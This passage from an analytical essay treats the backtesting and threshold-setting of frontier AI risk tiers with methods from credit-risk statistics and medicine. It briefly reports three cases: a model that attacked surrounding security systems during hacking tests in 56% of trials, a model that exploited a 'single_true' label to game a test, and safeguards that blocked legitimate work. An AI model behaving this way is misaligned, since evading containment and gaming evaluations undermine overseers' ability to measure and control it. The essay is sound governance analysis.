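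Correlation also weakens the evidence from a clean record. Pluto and Tasche repeated their example with an asset correlation of 12%, the lowest value in Basel II's formula for corporate loans. The 95% bounds for their three grades rose from 0.37% to 1.31%, from 0.43% to 1.45%, and from 0.99% to 2.78%. So 800 correlated borrowers with no defaults give about the same bound as 227 independent ones. Applying the same correlation to the three clean tiers raises their bounds from 7.2% to about 13%, from 9.5% to about 16%, and from 25.9% to about 34%.

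The 12% correlation is borrowed from corporate lending, and the correlation between AI failures could be much higher or lower. Banks can estimate the correlation between defaults from decades of data, but four failures in a register are too few for a usable estimate. An analyst should probably show the results for several values.

Watching for more years helps more than watching more borrowers in one year, because each year brings a partly new value of the common factor. When Pluto and Tasche followed the same 800 borrowers for five years without a default, the 95% bounds fell to 0.16%, 0.18% and 0.37%, about an eighth of the one-year bounds, with only five times the exposure. But they assumed that the common factor's value in one year was only weakly related to its value a few years later. A flaw in widely used agent software might go undiscovered for years, and the extra years would then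 help less.

Tasche describes a test that takes advantage of this by treating each year's default rate as a single observation. It assumes the years are roughly independent but makes no assumption about how borrowers within a year affect one another. In a simulation with five years of data, an estimated PD of 2% and a 1% significance level, the test nearly always detected a true PD of 5%, but detected a true PD of 2.5% only about one time in five. An AI register could use the same test, but it would take five years to collect the data, and the tiers would have to keep the same meaning throughout.

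### Starting from a prior

An upper bound depends on the chosen confidence level, and people can reasonably disagree about which to use. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) proposes a way to avoid that choice. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each level of risk is before seeing any data, then updates it with the observed defaults and uses the average of the updated distribution as the estimate.

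The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. If *k* of *n* independent borrowers default, the estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). In one of Tasche's examples, one of 1,000 borrowers defaults, and the uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.20%. That is twice the observed rate of 0.1% but well below the 95% upper bound of 0.47%. For 20 clean model-years, the estimate is 1/22, or 4.5%. For all 40 clean model-years in the three-tier example, it is 2.4%, compared with an upper bound of 7.2%.

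Unlike an upper bound, each of these numbers can be used as an estimate of the risk. A regulator deciding how much insurance a developer should carry, for example, would want such an estimate as well as an upper bound.

Tasche proved that, for independent defaults, the ordinary upper bounds equal the Bayesian ones under a particular prior that gives slightly more weight to high risks. With that prior, 95% of the updated distribution after 20 clean model-years lies below 13.9%, the same as the ordinary bound. A uniform prior gives 13.3%, so the ordinary bound is only slightly more cautious.

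The Bayesian estimate also adjusts to correlation automatically. In Tasche's comparisons, it was similar to upper bounds at confidence levels between 50% and 75% when correlation was low, and at confidence levels of 75% or more when correlation was higher.

The main objection is that the prior is also a choice, and with little data it can determine the answer. Tasche found that ruling out all default probabilities above 10% in advance made almost no difference to his estimates, but his method is meant for loan portfolios, and a typical example has a thousand borrowers. With only ten clean model-years and a uniform prior, the estimated yearly risk is 8.3%. Ruling out every risk above 10% in advance lowers the estimate from the same record to 4.1%.

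Other researchers have built priors from expert judgement, which may suit AI better than priors that assume no knowledge. Before releasing a model, OpenAI could publish its internal estimates of the probability of severe harm, and outsiders could then update them as incidents did or did not occur. A developer with an optimistic prior would still look good for a long time, because a few years without incidents would hardly change it. Outsiders should therefore run the same update with a more pessimistic prior and publish both results.

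## When the tier changes the outcome

The safeguards that a High rating triggers may prevent the harm it warned of, and the rating can then look like a mistake. The argument goes like this:

1. A developer puts a model in a high tier because, without extra safeguards, the model would be more likely to cause harm than a low-tier model.
2. The high tier triggers safeguards that low-tier models don't get.
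3. Those safeguards prevent most of the harm.
4. A backtest counts only the harm that happened, with the safeguards in place.
5. High-tier models can therefore have as few incidents as low-tier models, or fewer, even if every model is in the right tier.
6. A developer that put harmless models in its high tier could have the same record, so incident counts alone can't distinguish a correct high rating from a needless one.

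Most of the premises describe how tiers and backtests work. The uncertain one is that safeguards prevent most of the harm. The further apart the tiers were to begin with, the more harm safeguards must prevent to spoil the ranking.

### How a correct ranking reverses

Suppose a developer has 50 models in each of two tiers, and gives safeguards only to the high tier. All the figures are invented.

| | Low tier | High tier |
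|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of an incident without safeguards | 4% | 20% |
| Expected failures without safeguards | 2 | 10 |
| Reduction in risk from safeguards | none | 90% |
| Yearly risk as deployed | 4% | 2% |
| Expected failures as deployed | 2 | 1 |

If the failures match these expectations, the safeguards change the Gini ratio from 0.38 to −0.17. The negative ratio means the tiers rank models worse than chance would, even though this developer put every model in the right tier.

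The ranking reverses if safeguards cut the high tier's risk by more than 80%, because an 80% cut lowers it to 4%, the same as the low tier's. A 50% cut would only narrow the gap, from five times the low tier's failure rate to two and a half times.

Calibration tests become misleading too. If the developer had correctly stated an inherent risk of 20%, an analyst would expect ten failures in the high tier and find one. At a 20% risk, the chance of one failure or none would be about 1 in 5,000, so a binomial test would firmly reject the figure even though it was correct.

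A second developer might fill its high tier with 50 models with an inherent risk of only 2% and add safeguards that do nothing. It should also expect one failure. The two developers' records would look the same, even though the first prevented nine failures and the second prevented none.

Acting on such a record is dangerous. If the first developer concluded that its high-tier models were safe and dropped the safeguards, it should expect ten failures the next year. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, simulated a similar mistake with a system that warns of bad outcomes. About half of the cases ended badly without the system and about 1 in 33 with it. When the researchers retrained the system on data from the successful period, the new version underestimated the risk, and outcomes got worse again.

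Hospitals have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not drop dangerously, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

### Credit ratings can make themselves come true

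A poor credit grade can also change the outcome, but usually by making default more likely, because a downgrade can raise a firm's borrowing costs. Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, lists several ways this can happen. Investors may think less of the firm, regulations may limit who can hold its bonds, or its loan contracts may contain triggers that raise the interest rate when its rating falls. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of firms reported having such triggers.

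Suppose two firms each have a 4% chance of default, and an agency mistakenly gives one of them a worse grade. If lenders then charge that firm more interest, and this raises its risk to 6%, the agency will seem to have spotted a real difference. This feedback makes the grades look more accurate than they were, which is the opposite of the effect AI safeguards have on risk tiers.

The problem is milder in credit because the feedback doesn't hide the risk the grade indicated, but it can still be serious. In Manso's model, a lenient agency and a tough one can both be accurate about the same firm, because lenient ratings keep interest low and tough ones drive it up. In his main numerical example, bankruptcy costs were about 10% of the firm's assets under the tough agency and almost nothing under the lenient one. An agency's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its ratings did any good.

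### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. According to a 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also titled *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued as early as 1928 that this influence made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true if a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

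Tiers break that condition. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to every model whose published risk is 10% or more, and one model has a 20% risk without safeguards and a 2% risk with them. No figure the developer publishes for that model can match its true risk, because a figure below 10% leaves the risk at 20%, and a figure of 10% or more lowers it to 2%.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can get around this by choosing some forecasts at random. With many such models, the developer could publish a figure just under 10% for four in nine of them and exactly 10% for the rest. On average, 10% of the models would then have an incident, as forecast, but the developer would have left four in nine dangerous models without safeguards. Perdomo warns that forecasts can meet strict standards of calibration and still explain none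 of the variation in outcomes.

A related result from medicine makes calibration look even less suitable as a goal. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) studied models that help doctors decide whom to treat. They proved that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect. By the same logic, if a developer added safeguards and its estimate of inherent risk still matched the incident rate, the safeguards would have achieved nothing.

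Good discrimination can also be a bad sign. In one of their examples, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, although such tumours respond better to it. They die sooner, so the model separates short-lived from long-lived patients better than before. In the two-tier example, a Gini of 0.38 after the developer added safeguards would be bad news, because we would expect that score if the safeguards did nothing.

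### Estimating what would have happened

To test a claim about inherent risk, we need to know how often high-tier models would fail without their safeguards. Lenders lack similar information about rejected applicants, which is known as the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this at a company that made small loans, where staff could check whether approved borrowers had repaid but not whether rejected applicants would have.

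One remedy is to calculate the best and worst cases. In the two-tier example, one of the 50 high-tier models failed. If safeguards never cause incidents, that model would have failed without them too, and any number of the other 49 might also have failed. The inherent risk is therefore between 2% and 100%, a range so wide that it is almost useless. Even then, the range holds only if each model's outcome depends on its own safeguards alone, which is doubtful for AI because attackers who can't use one model may switch to another.

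Researchers can get a more precise answer if they accept more assumptions. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, estimate each patient's risk under a specified treatment plan and test those estimates on patients who followed it. They give extra weight to patients whose characteristics made them unlikely to do so. If a patient had a one in four chance of going untreated and did go untreated, that patient counts four times. The method needs three main assumptions:

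- **Exchangeability:** treated and untreated cases with the same recorded characteristics don't differ in some other way that affects the outcome. AI developers may strengthen safeguards because of private worries that no outsider can record.
- **Consistency:** the treatment means the same thing in the data as in the prediction. OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026, so "High with safeguards" has meant something different each time.
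- **Positivity:** every kind of case has some chance of going untreated. A tier that always triggers safeguards rules this out.

The biggest obstacle is the lack of positivity. In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) simulated a rule much like a risk tier, under which 95% of patients with a predicted risk above 18% received a treatment that halved the odds of a bad outcome. The model's AUC was 0.67 when nobody received treatment but appeared to be 0.59 under the rule. Leaving out the treated patients gave 0.60. Reweighting the untreated patients gave 0.57, but the result varied too much between simulations to be of much use. When the researchers assigned treatment at random instead, leaving out the treated patients gave the correct AUC.

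### Where a comparison might come from

Since the usual corrections fail, an analyst has to look for situations in which similar models had different safeguards.

Developers could count blocked attempts as if they were incidents. Suppose a filter stops 300 apparent attacks in a year. If 10% were real and 20% of those would have succeeded, the filter prevented six incidents. The estimate falls below one if the shares were 2% and 5%, and rises to 45 if they were 30% and 50%. Many blocked requests will be innocent. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may stop legitimate work, including tasks that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity. The count also leaves out criminals who never try because they expect to fail. To compare tiers, the developer would need to run the same filter on its low-tier models, if necessary only recording what it would have blocked. Even then, the count would be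 better evidence of how often people try to misuse a model than of how much harm they would do.

Tests without safeguards avoid the guesswork about who was a real attacker. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra, which is in a higher tier, never did. This order reverses the tiers, even though OpenAI had switched off the outer safeguards. That is partly because the test measures what models tend to do, which the cyber tiers don't cover, and partly because some safeguards are inside the model. OpenAI trained Astra to respect security restrictions, and switching off a filter doesn't undo that training. A test has no real criminals or victims, so it can show that a model would attempt something harmful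 but not how often harm would follow.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the closest equivalent to a release without safeguards, because users can remove any safeguards they come with. An analyst could find one that scores about as well on tests as a model rated High and count the incidents involving it. But nobody knows how much people use it, and by the time it matches the High model, defenders may have fixed many of the flaws that attackers would have used.

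Attackers can switch models, which causes a further bias. Suppose that ten criminals would each cause one incident, and that five would use the High model and five the open one if neither had safeguards. If the High model's safeguards drive its five to the open model, the analyst will see ten incidents there and none with the High model. The safeguards will appear to have prevented ten incidents, though they prevented none.

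Staggered releases make it possible to compare customers who have different levels of access to the same model. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, while other users got a more restricted version. The people with the most access are the ones OpenAI trusts most, so a low incident rate among them is weak evidence of what criminals would do with the same access. If OpenAI chose at random which approved applicants got access first, the comparison would be fair for accidents, but it wouldn't cover misuse by people who could never get approval.

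van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a randomized trial the best way to find out whether a prediction model is safe to use. It would be wrong to give the public a dangerous model without safeguards for the sake of an experiment. A developer could instead add the high tier's safeguards for a random half of the companies that use its low-tier models. If those companies had 90% fewer incidents, and if the safeguards worked equally well in the high tier, an observed risk of 2% there would imply an inherent risk of 2% / (1 − 0.9) = 20%. The answer is very sensitive to the trial's result, since a reduction of 80% would imply an inherent risk of 10%, and one of 95% would imply 40%. Safeguards that stop casual misuse of a weak model may also do much less against skilled attackers using a strong one.

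The last option is to compare incidents before and after a developer changes its safeguards. Suppose incidents with model X fall from 12 to 6 a quarter after such a change, with the same amount of use. Over the same period, incidents with model Y, whose safeguards stayed the same, fall from 10 to 8. Without the change, X would probably have followed the same trend and fallen to 9.6, so the safeguards cut its incidents by about 38%, not 50%. This assumes that X and Y would otherwise have moved together, and that attackers didn't move from X to Y. Developers also tend to tighten safeguards after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably have been better even without the change.

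I think dated changes are the most promising of these comparisons for deployed models, because they use real incidents and don't require anyone to withhold protection. But OpenAI changes its safeguards at each launch, when the model also changes, so it's hard to separate the effects of the two. A developer could fix this by strengthening the safeguards on an existing model a few months before its next launch and publishing the date of the change.

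### Can a high tier ever be wrong?

If a developer makes only a single vague claim about a model's risk, it can defend that claim whatever happens. If incidents occur, it can say the model was as dangerous as it warned, and if none occur, it can say the safeguards worked. If it instead predicts inherent risk (without safeguards) and residual risk (with them) separately, each prediction can be proved wrong.

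Doctors already test such pairs of predictions. Keogh and van Geloven used data on 43,190 people waiting for a liver transplant in the United States to predict each person's risk of dying, or of becoming too ill to stay on the list, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Both averages were close to the estimated outcomes, but the AUC, which measures how well predictions rank people by risk, was 0.781 without a transplant and only 0.552 with one. AI tiers could likewise rank models well by inherent risk but poorly by residual risk.

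Suppose the developer in the two-tier example reports that its high tier has an inherent risk of 20%, which safeguards cut by 90% to a residual risk of 2%. Ordinary incident counts can refute the residual risk figure. If four or more of the 50 models fail, the binomial test rejects 2% at the 5% level.

Outside testers can check the safeguards by trying to get past them. If they find that the safeguards would stop only half of realistic attacks, an inherent risk of 20% implies a residual risk of about 10%, or about five expected failures among the 50 models. The chance of seeing one failure or none would then be about 3%. The developer could no longer attribute the clean record to its safeguards, and its estimate of inherent risk was probably too high. This check depends on how closely the testers imitate real attackers, who may be less skilled or may give up when they hear that the safeguards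 exist.

Ratings that were too low remain easier to refute, because low-tier models don't get the extra safeguards.

OpenAI already records why it considers a model's residual risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. If it published those conditions before each release, outsiders would know in advance what evidence should lead it to reconsider.

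## Where the line between tiers is drawn

Even a developer that publishes separate predictions of inherent and residual risk has to decide where one tier ends and the next begins. Critics often call these thresholds arbitrary, which can mean at least four things. The threshold may divide a continuous quantity into steps. Its wording may be vague. The test used as a proxy for it may be a poor guide to the danger, or so easy that every new model passes. Or the developer may never have worked out how much risk the threshold allows. These faults have different remedies, and some are much worse than others.

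### Cutting a continuum into steps

A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research by doubling the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. Progress at 1.9 times the normal pace, a 65-fold gain, would stay below the threshold but be almost as alarming.

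Any cut-off treats some nearly identical cases differently. This does little harm if few models fall near the line, which so far has been true of OpenAI's line between High and Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and its successor, Astra, Critical, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports widely separated test results for the two. Astra broke 10 of 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's internal systems, while Sol broke one. When Irregular, an outside security lab, tested the models on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Moving the line slightly would probably not have changed either rating.

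A tier also hides differences between the models in it. OpenAI used to have Low and Medium tiers as well, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the 2025 revision, defends them because they let outsiders place a model on a scale from 0 to 4. Publishing a model's test scores next to its tier would restore most of that detail.

### Vague wording

A model can reach Critical by breaking into "many hardened" critical systems without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks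 on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven "Elite" challenges.

Readers may disagree about whether this amounts to "many hardened" systems. OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold, which seems reasonable for a model that can break into a current browser by itself. A stricter assessor could have chosen High based on the same results. Any later dispute over the rating may be about the meaning of "many" rather than Astra's capabilities.

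Developers can fix some vague wording. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described its research threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, and the two need not have the same effect. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. But outsiders still can't easily check whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, found that the company's assessment relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

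OpenAI's 2021 baseline for help with biological weapons has an exact date, but it gets harder every year to find a control group that works only with 2021 tools. A baseline that moves with the available technology avoids this problem, but it lets risk build up through small increases. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by an industry body, calls this "risk creep". Suppose a threshold applies to any model that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by five percentage points. Five models in a row could each add three points without crossing it, although together they would add 15. With a fixed baseline, the second model would cross the threshold because the total increase would be six points.

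### Weak and worn-out proxies

OpenAI uses four automated tests to help decide whether a model is High in biology. Astra often refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound on its scores by counting every refusal as a success.

| Test | Cut-off | Source of the cut-off | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Roughly the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.8% | 63.1% |
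| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Most common expert answer to each question | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two cut-offs on its raw scores and three after the adjustment. OpenAI is considering retiring the last two tests because they may be saturated, meaning that strong models all score too well to be distinguished. That would leave two tests, with Astra above the cut-off on one and below it on the other. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, but acknowledged that laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

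Models have saturated the cyber tests faster, and OpenAI retired both of its automated tests for High capability as a result. Astra then scored 100% on a public replacement, ExploitBench, even at its lowest reasoning effort, perhaps partly because it had memorized old flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one, from 2024, that it had memorized.

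Low scores can mislead too. One retired biology test asked models to pick out proteins that would bind to a target, but didn't tell them that each set of five contained exactly one that would bind. Some early versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

For a backtest, using a test that measures the wrong ability is a more serious fault than placing the cut-off between two similar models, because no cut-off on that test will separate dangerous models from safe ones.

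### Cut-offs with no stated risk behind them

The 80th percentile of experts is easy to understand, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it relates to the chance of an attack. OpenAI based the cut-offs for three new tests of Critical capability in biology on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. For one test, it also used a statistical baseline. OpenAI admits that setting the cut-offs was difficult.

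On most of these tests, the exact cut-off made no difference. Astra scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations change a protein, against a cut-off of 0.60, so OpenAI would have had to lower the cut-off by a third to change the result. The scores were closer to the cut-off on an older test of whether altered viral shells would package correctly, where Astra scored 0.528 and Sol scored 0.529. Both would have passed a cut-off of 0.52 instead of 0.60.

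Regulators in some other industries set limits on the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Even readers who disagree with these limits can tell how much risk they allow.

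### Compute thresholds, exact but remote from risk

Laws often use a much more precise threshold, the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶, as California's SB 53 does now. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and two auditors should get nearly the same answer.

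Training compute is a poor guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues describe it as a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's illustration. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, and would fall below both lines even though its abilities were the same.

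A compute threshold is therefore almost free of vagueness, but the other complaints apply strongly to it. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely.

### What Anthropic learned from its thresholds

Anthropic built its first policy in 2023 on if-then commitments to add certain safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. It also hoped that crossing a threshold would be a public event, and that the evidence it shared would convince other companies and governments that they had to act too.

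This mostly didn't happen. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly come close to some of them, but the available tests could not show whether they had crossed them, as with the ambiguous biology results described earlier. Anthropic could respond to this uncertainty by adding its own safeguards as a precaution, but the uncertainty was a weak argument for asking everyone else to do the same.

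Ambiguity was one of three reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy. The others were a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards at the higher levels that no company could achieve alone. Anthropic considered defining those levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

Version 3 instead separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. The company also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and will have outside experts review its Risk Reports in some circumstances.

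In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point out that the new policy dropped an implied commitment to pause if safeguards fell short. The new policy also removed a lower research threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Williams and Freund disliked the changes at first but came to see them more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep.

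Version 3 addresses the weak proxies, since written arguments can include evidence that a fixed test would miss. But it doesn't state an acceptable level of risk, and it makes models harder to compare. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

### Deriving a line from costs and losses

Decision analysts have a simple rule for when a precaution is worth its cost. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a model causes a certain loss without safeguards, *L* the size of that loss, *r* the share of the risk that the safeguards remove, and *C* their yearly cost. On average the safeguards save *p* × *r* × *L* a year, so a developer should add them when that is more than *C*:

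*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million a year and halve the risk of a $10 billion loss. The line is then an annual risk of $50 million / (0.5 × $10 billion) = 1%. A model with a 3% risk should have the safeguards, but one with a 0.2% risk doesn't need them.

| Loss | Risk above which the safeguards are worth their cost |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% |
| $10 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% |

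Where the line falls depends heavily on the size of the loss. OpenAI's two frameworks have nearly identical cyber tiers but define severe harm very differently. The smallest loss that the Frontier Governance Framework covers is $1 billion, while the Preparedness Framework refers to hundreds of billions. If safeguards cost the same and worked equally well under both, the line would be at 10% for the $1 billion loss and below 0.1% for the larger one.

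The same rule can place a second line for a stricter tier. If further safeguards cost another $400 million a year and removed another 40% of the original $10 billion risk, they would be worth adding above a probability of $400 million / (0.4 × $10 billion) = 10%.

The line is only as accurate as the estimates of *C* and *L*. *C* should include legitimate work that the safeguards block, and *L* should include losses to everyone, not just to the developer. A company that expected to pay only a twentieth of a $10 billion loss would set its line at 20% instead of 1%. Deaths also need a monetary value, and many people would want a lower line for a catastrophe than its average cost suggests.

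### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The 1% line is what Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. OpenAI's High and Critical are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do.

Koessler and colleagues make five arguments for risk thresholds:

- They concern harm to society directly, so they can't be set on a harmless capability by mistake.
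- They can use the same units for different dangers. Capability thresholds may allow much more risk in one field than in another without anyone noticing.
- They link risk estimates to decisions, so a company can't make an estimate and then ignore it.
- A company that sets its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.
- They leave developers free to find better or cheaper safeguards.

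The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and companies know their models while governments know more about attackers. AI also has so many uses that someone must decide which harms to count. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate, and a complicated calculation can make that estimate look more objective than it is. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits in different industries and countries range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

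Koessler and colleagues conclude that developers should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. To set a capability threshold, a developer chooses an acceptable level of risk, maps the ways a model could lead to harm, and works out which capabilities would raise the risk above that level.

Suppose the limit is a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack, and 20 groups a year would try to use the model for one. The line should be at the capability that gives each group a 0.05% chance of success, since 20 × 0.05% = 1%. If the number of groups could be anything from 2 to 200, the line could be anywhere from 0.5% to 0.005%. The developer also has to find a test score that corresponds to such a small chance. The result is a rough guess, but it shows which assumption matters most, and a later count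 of attempted attacks could correct it.

### Risk matrices

Organisations that can't estimate probabilities often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a rating in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

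In a hypothetical risk matrix, a likelihood is high if it exceeds 50%, and a loss is high if it exceeds $500 million. A hazard is Low if neither is high, Medium if one is, and High if both are.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Loss | Rating | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $350 million | Low | $140 million |
| B | 70% | $50 million | Medium | $35 million |

Hazard A causes four times as much harm on average but gets the lower rating. Cox showed that when more likely hazards tend to be less severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks may well follow this pattern, with frequent small break-ins and very rare catastrophes. A developer that combined likelihood and severity in a matrix could therefore get a negative Gini ratio, even if it estimated both well.

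### The case for a rough line

A roughly placed line can still be far better than none. In the 1% example, suppose the developer puts the line at 2% instead. A model with a 1.5% risk then goes without safeguards that would have saved $75 million a year on average and cost $50 million, so the mistake costs $25 million. A developer with no line at all might leave a model with a 10% risk unprotected, at a cost of $450 million. Misplacing a line slightly costs little because it affects only models for which the safeguards' benefit is close to their cost.

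A threshold can also force a busy company to make a decision. In August 2026, after a few days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It later delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The threshold had an effect despite its vague wording. Anthropic likewise credits its old policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons.

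Lines between tiers also help companies coordinate. The Frontier Model Forum values if-then triggers because developers can agree on them before a danger appears, and so avoid acting too early or too late. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm has published a framework that covers advanced cyber threats, though thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate.

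The last advantage is that outsiders can check whether a company kept its word, but this requires a clear threshold and a clear duty once a model crosses it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critique of the 2025 revision, objects that the revision's sections on safeguards commit the company to little because they don't specify how confident it must be that the safeguards work. A compute threshold is easy to audit, but OpenAI's Critical threshold is much harder, so a company with a commercial reason to stay below it has some room to judge that its models do.

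### Using outcomes to move the line

A backtest can help place the line between tiers by showing how the results would change if the line moved. In an example with invented figures, a developer applies safeguards to every model that scores 60 or more on a test. The safeguards cost $50 million per model-year and halve the risk of incidents, each of which costs $1 billion.

| Score | Model-years | Safeguards | Incidents | Estimated incidents without safeguards |
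|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 30 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 20–39 | 20 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 40–59 | 10 | No | 2 | 2 |
| 60–79 | 10 | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| 80–100 | 5 | Yes | 1 | 2 |

The analyst can now estimate the total cost of each possible cut-off:

| Cut-off | Protected model-years | Cost of safeguards | Expected incidents | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | $2.25 billion | 3.5 | $5.75 billion |
| 40 | 25 | $1.25 billion | 4 | $5.25 billion |
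| 60 (current) | 15 | $0.75 billion | 5 | $5.75 billion |
| 80 | 5 | $0.25 billion | 6 | $6.25 billion |

The best cut-off is a score of 40, which agrees with the cost-loss rule. That rule puts the line at a 10% risk, and models that scored from 20 to 39 had incidents in 5% of their model-years, while those that scored from 40 to 59 had them in 20%.

The evidence for moving the line is weak, though. If one of the two incidents in the 40–59 band involved another company's model, cut-offs of 40 and 60 would perform equally well. If the true risk in that band were 10% per model-year, two or more incidents in ten model-years would still happen about a quarter of the time. Rejecting a 10% risk at the 5% significance level would take four incidents.

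As with single ratings, a line that is too high is easier to detect than one that is too low, because models below the line have no extra safeguards. Above the line, the result depends on how well the safeguards work. If they removed 80% of the risk instead of half, the single incident in the 60–79 band would imply five incidents without safeguards instead of two.

None of this works if the developer publishes only the tier or keeps replacing the test. When a test is no longer useful, the developer would have to run the new test on its older models too, so that all its models have scores on the same scale. OpenAI already does part of this by reporting Sol's results next to Astra's on most of its new tests.

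## Incentives to grade leniently

OpenAI chooses the tests for its risk tiers, sets the cut-offs and decides whether each model meets them. It also pays for the extra safeguards if a model is rated High. A company in that position may be tempted to give more favourable grades than the evidence supports, which is called rating inflation. Unlike an inflated bond rating, which is too high on the scale, an inflated rating for an AI model is a risk tier that is too low.

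Credit rating agencies have had a similar incentive to grade leniently for about fifty years, and economists have tried to measure how much it has affected their ratings.

### How a credit rating gets inflated

A company that sells a bond usually pays for the bond's rating. A better rating lets the company borrow more cheaply, so it would like a lenient agency. Investors would prefer an accurate agency, but they use the ratings for free.

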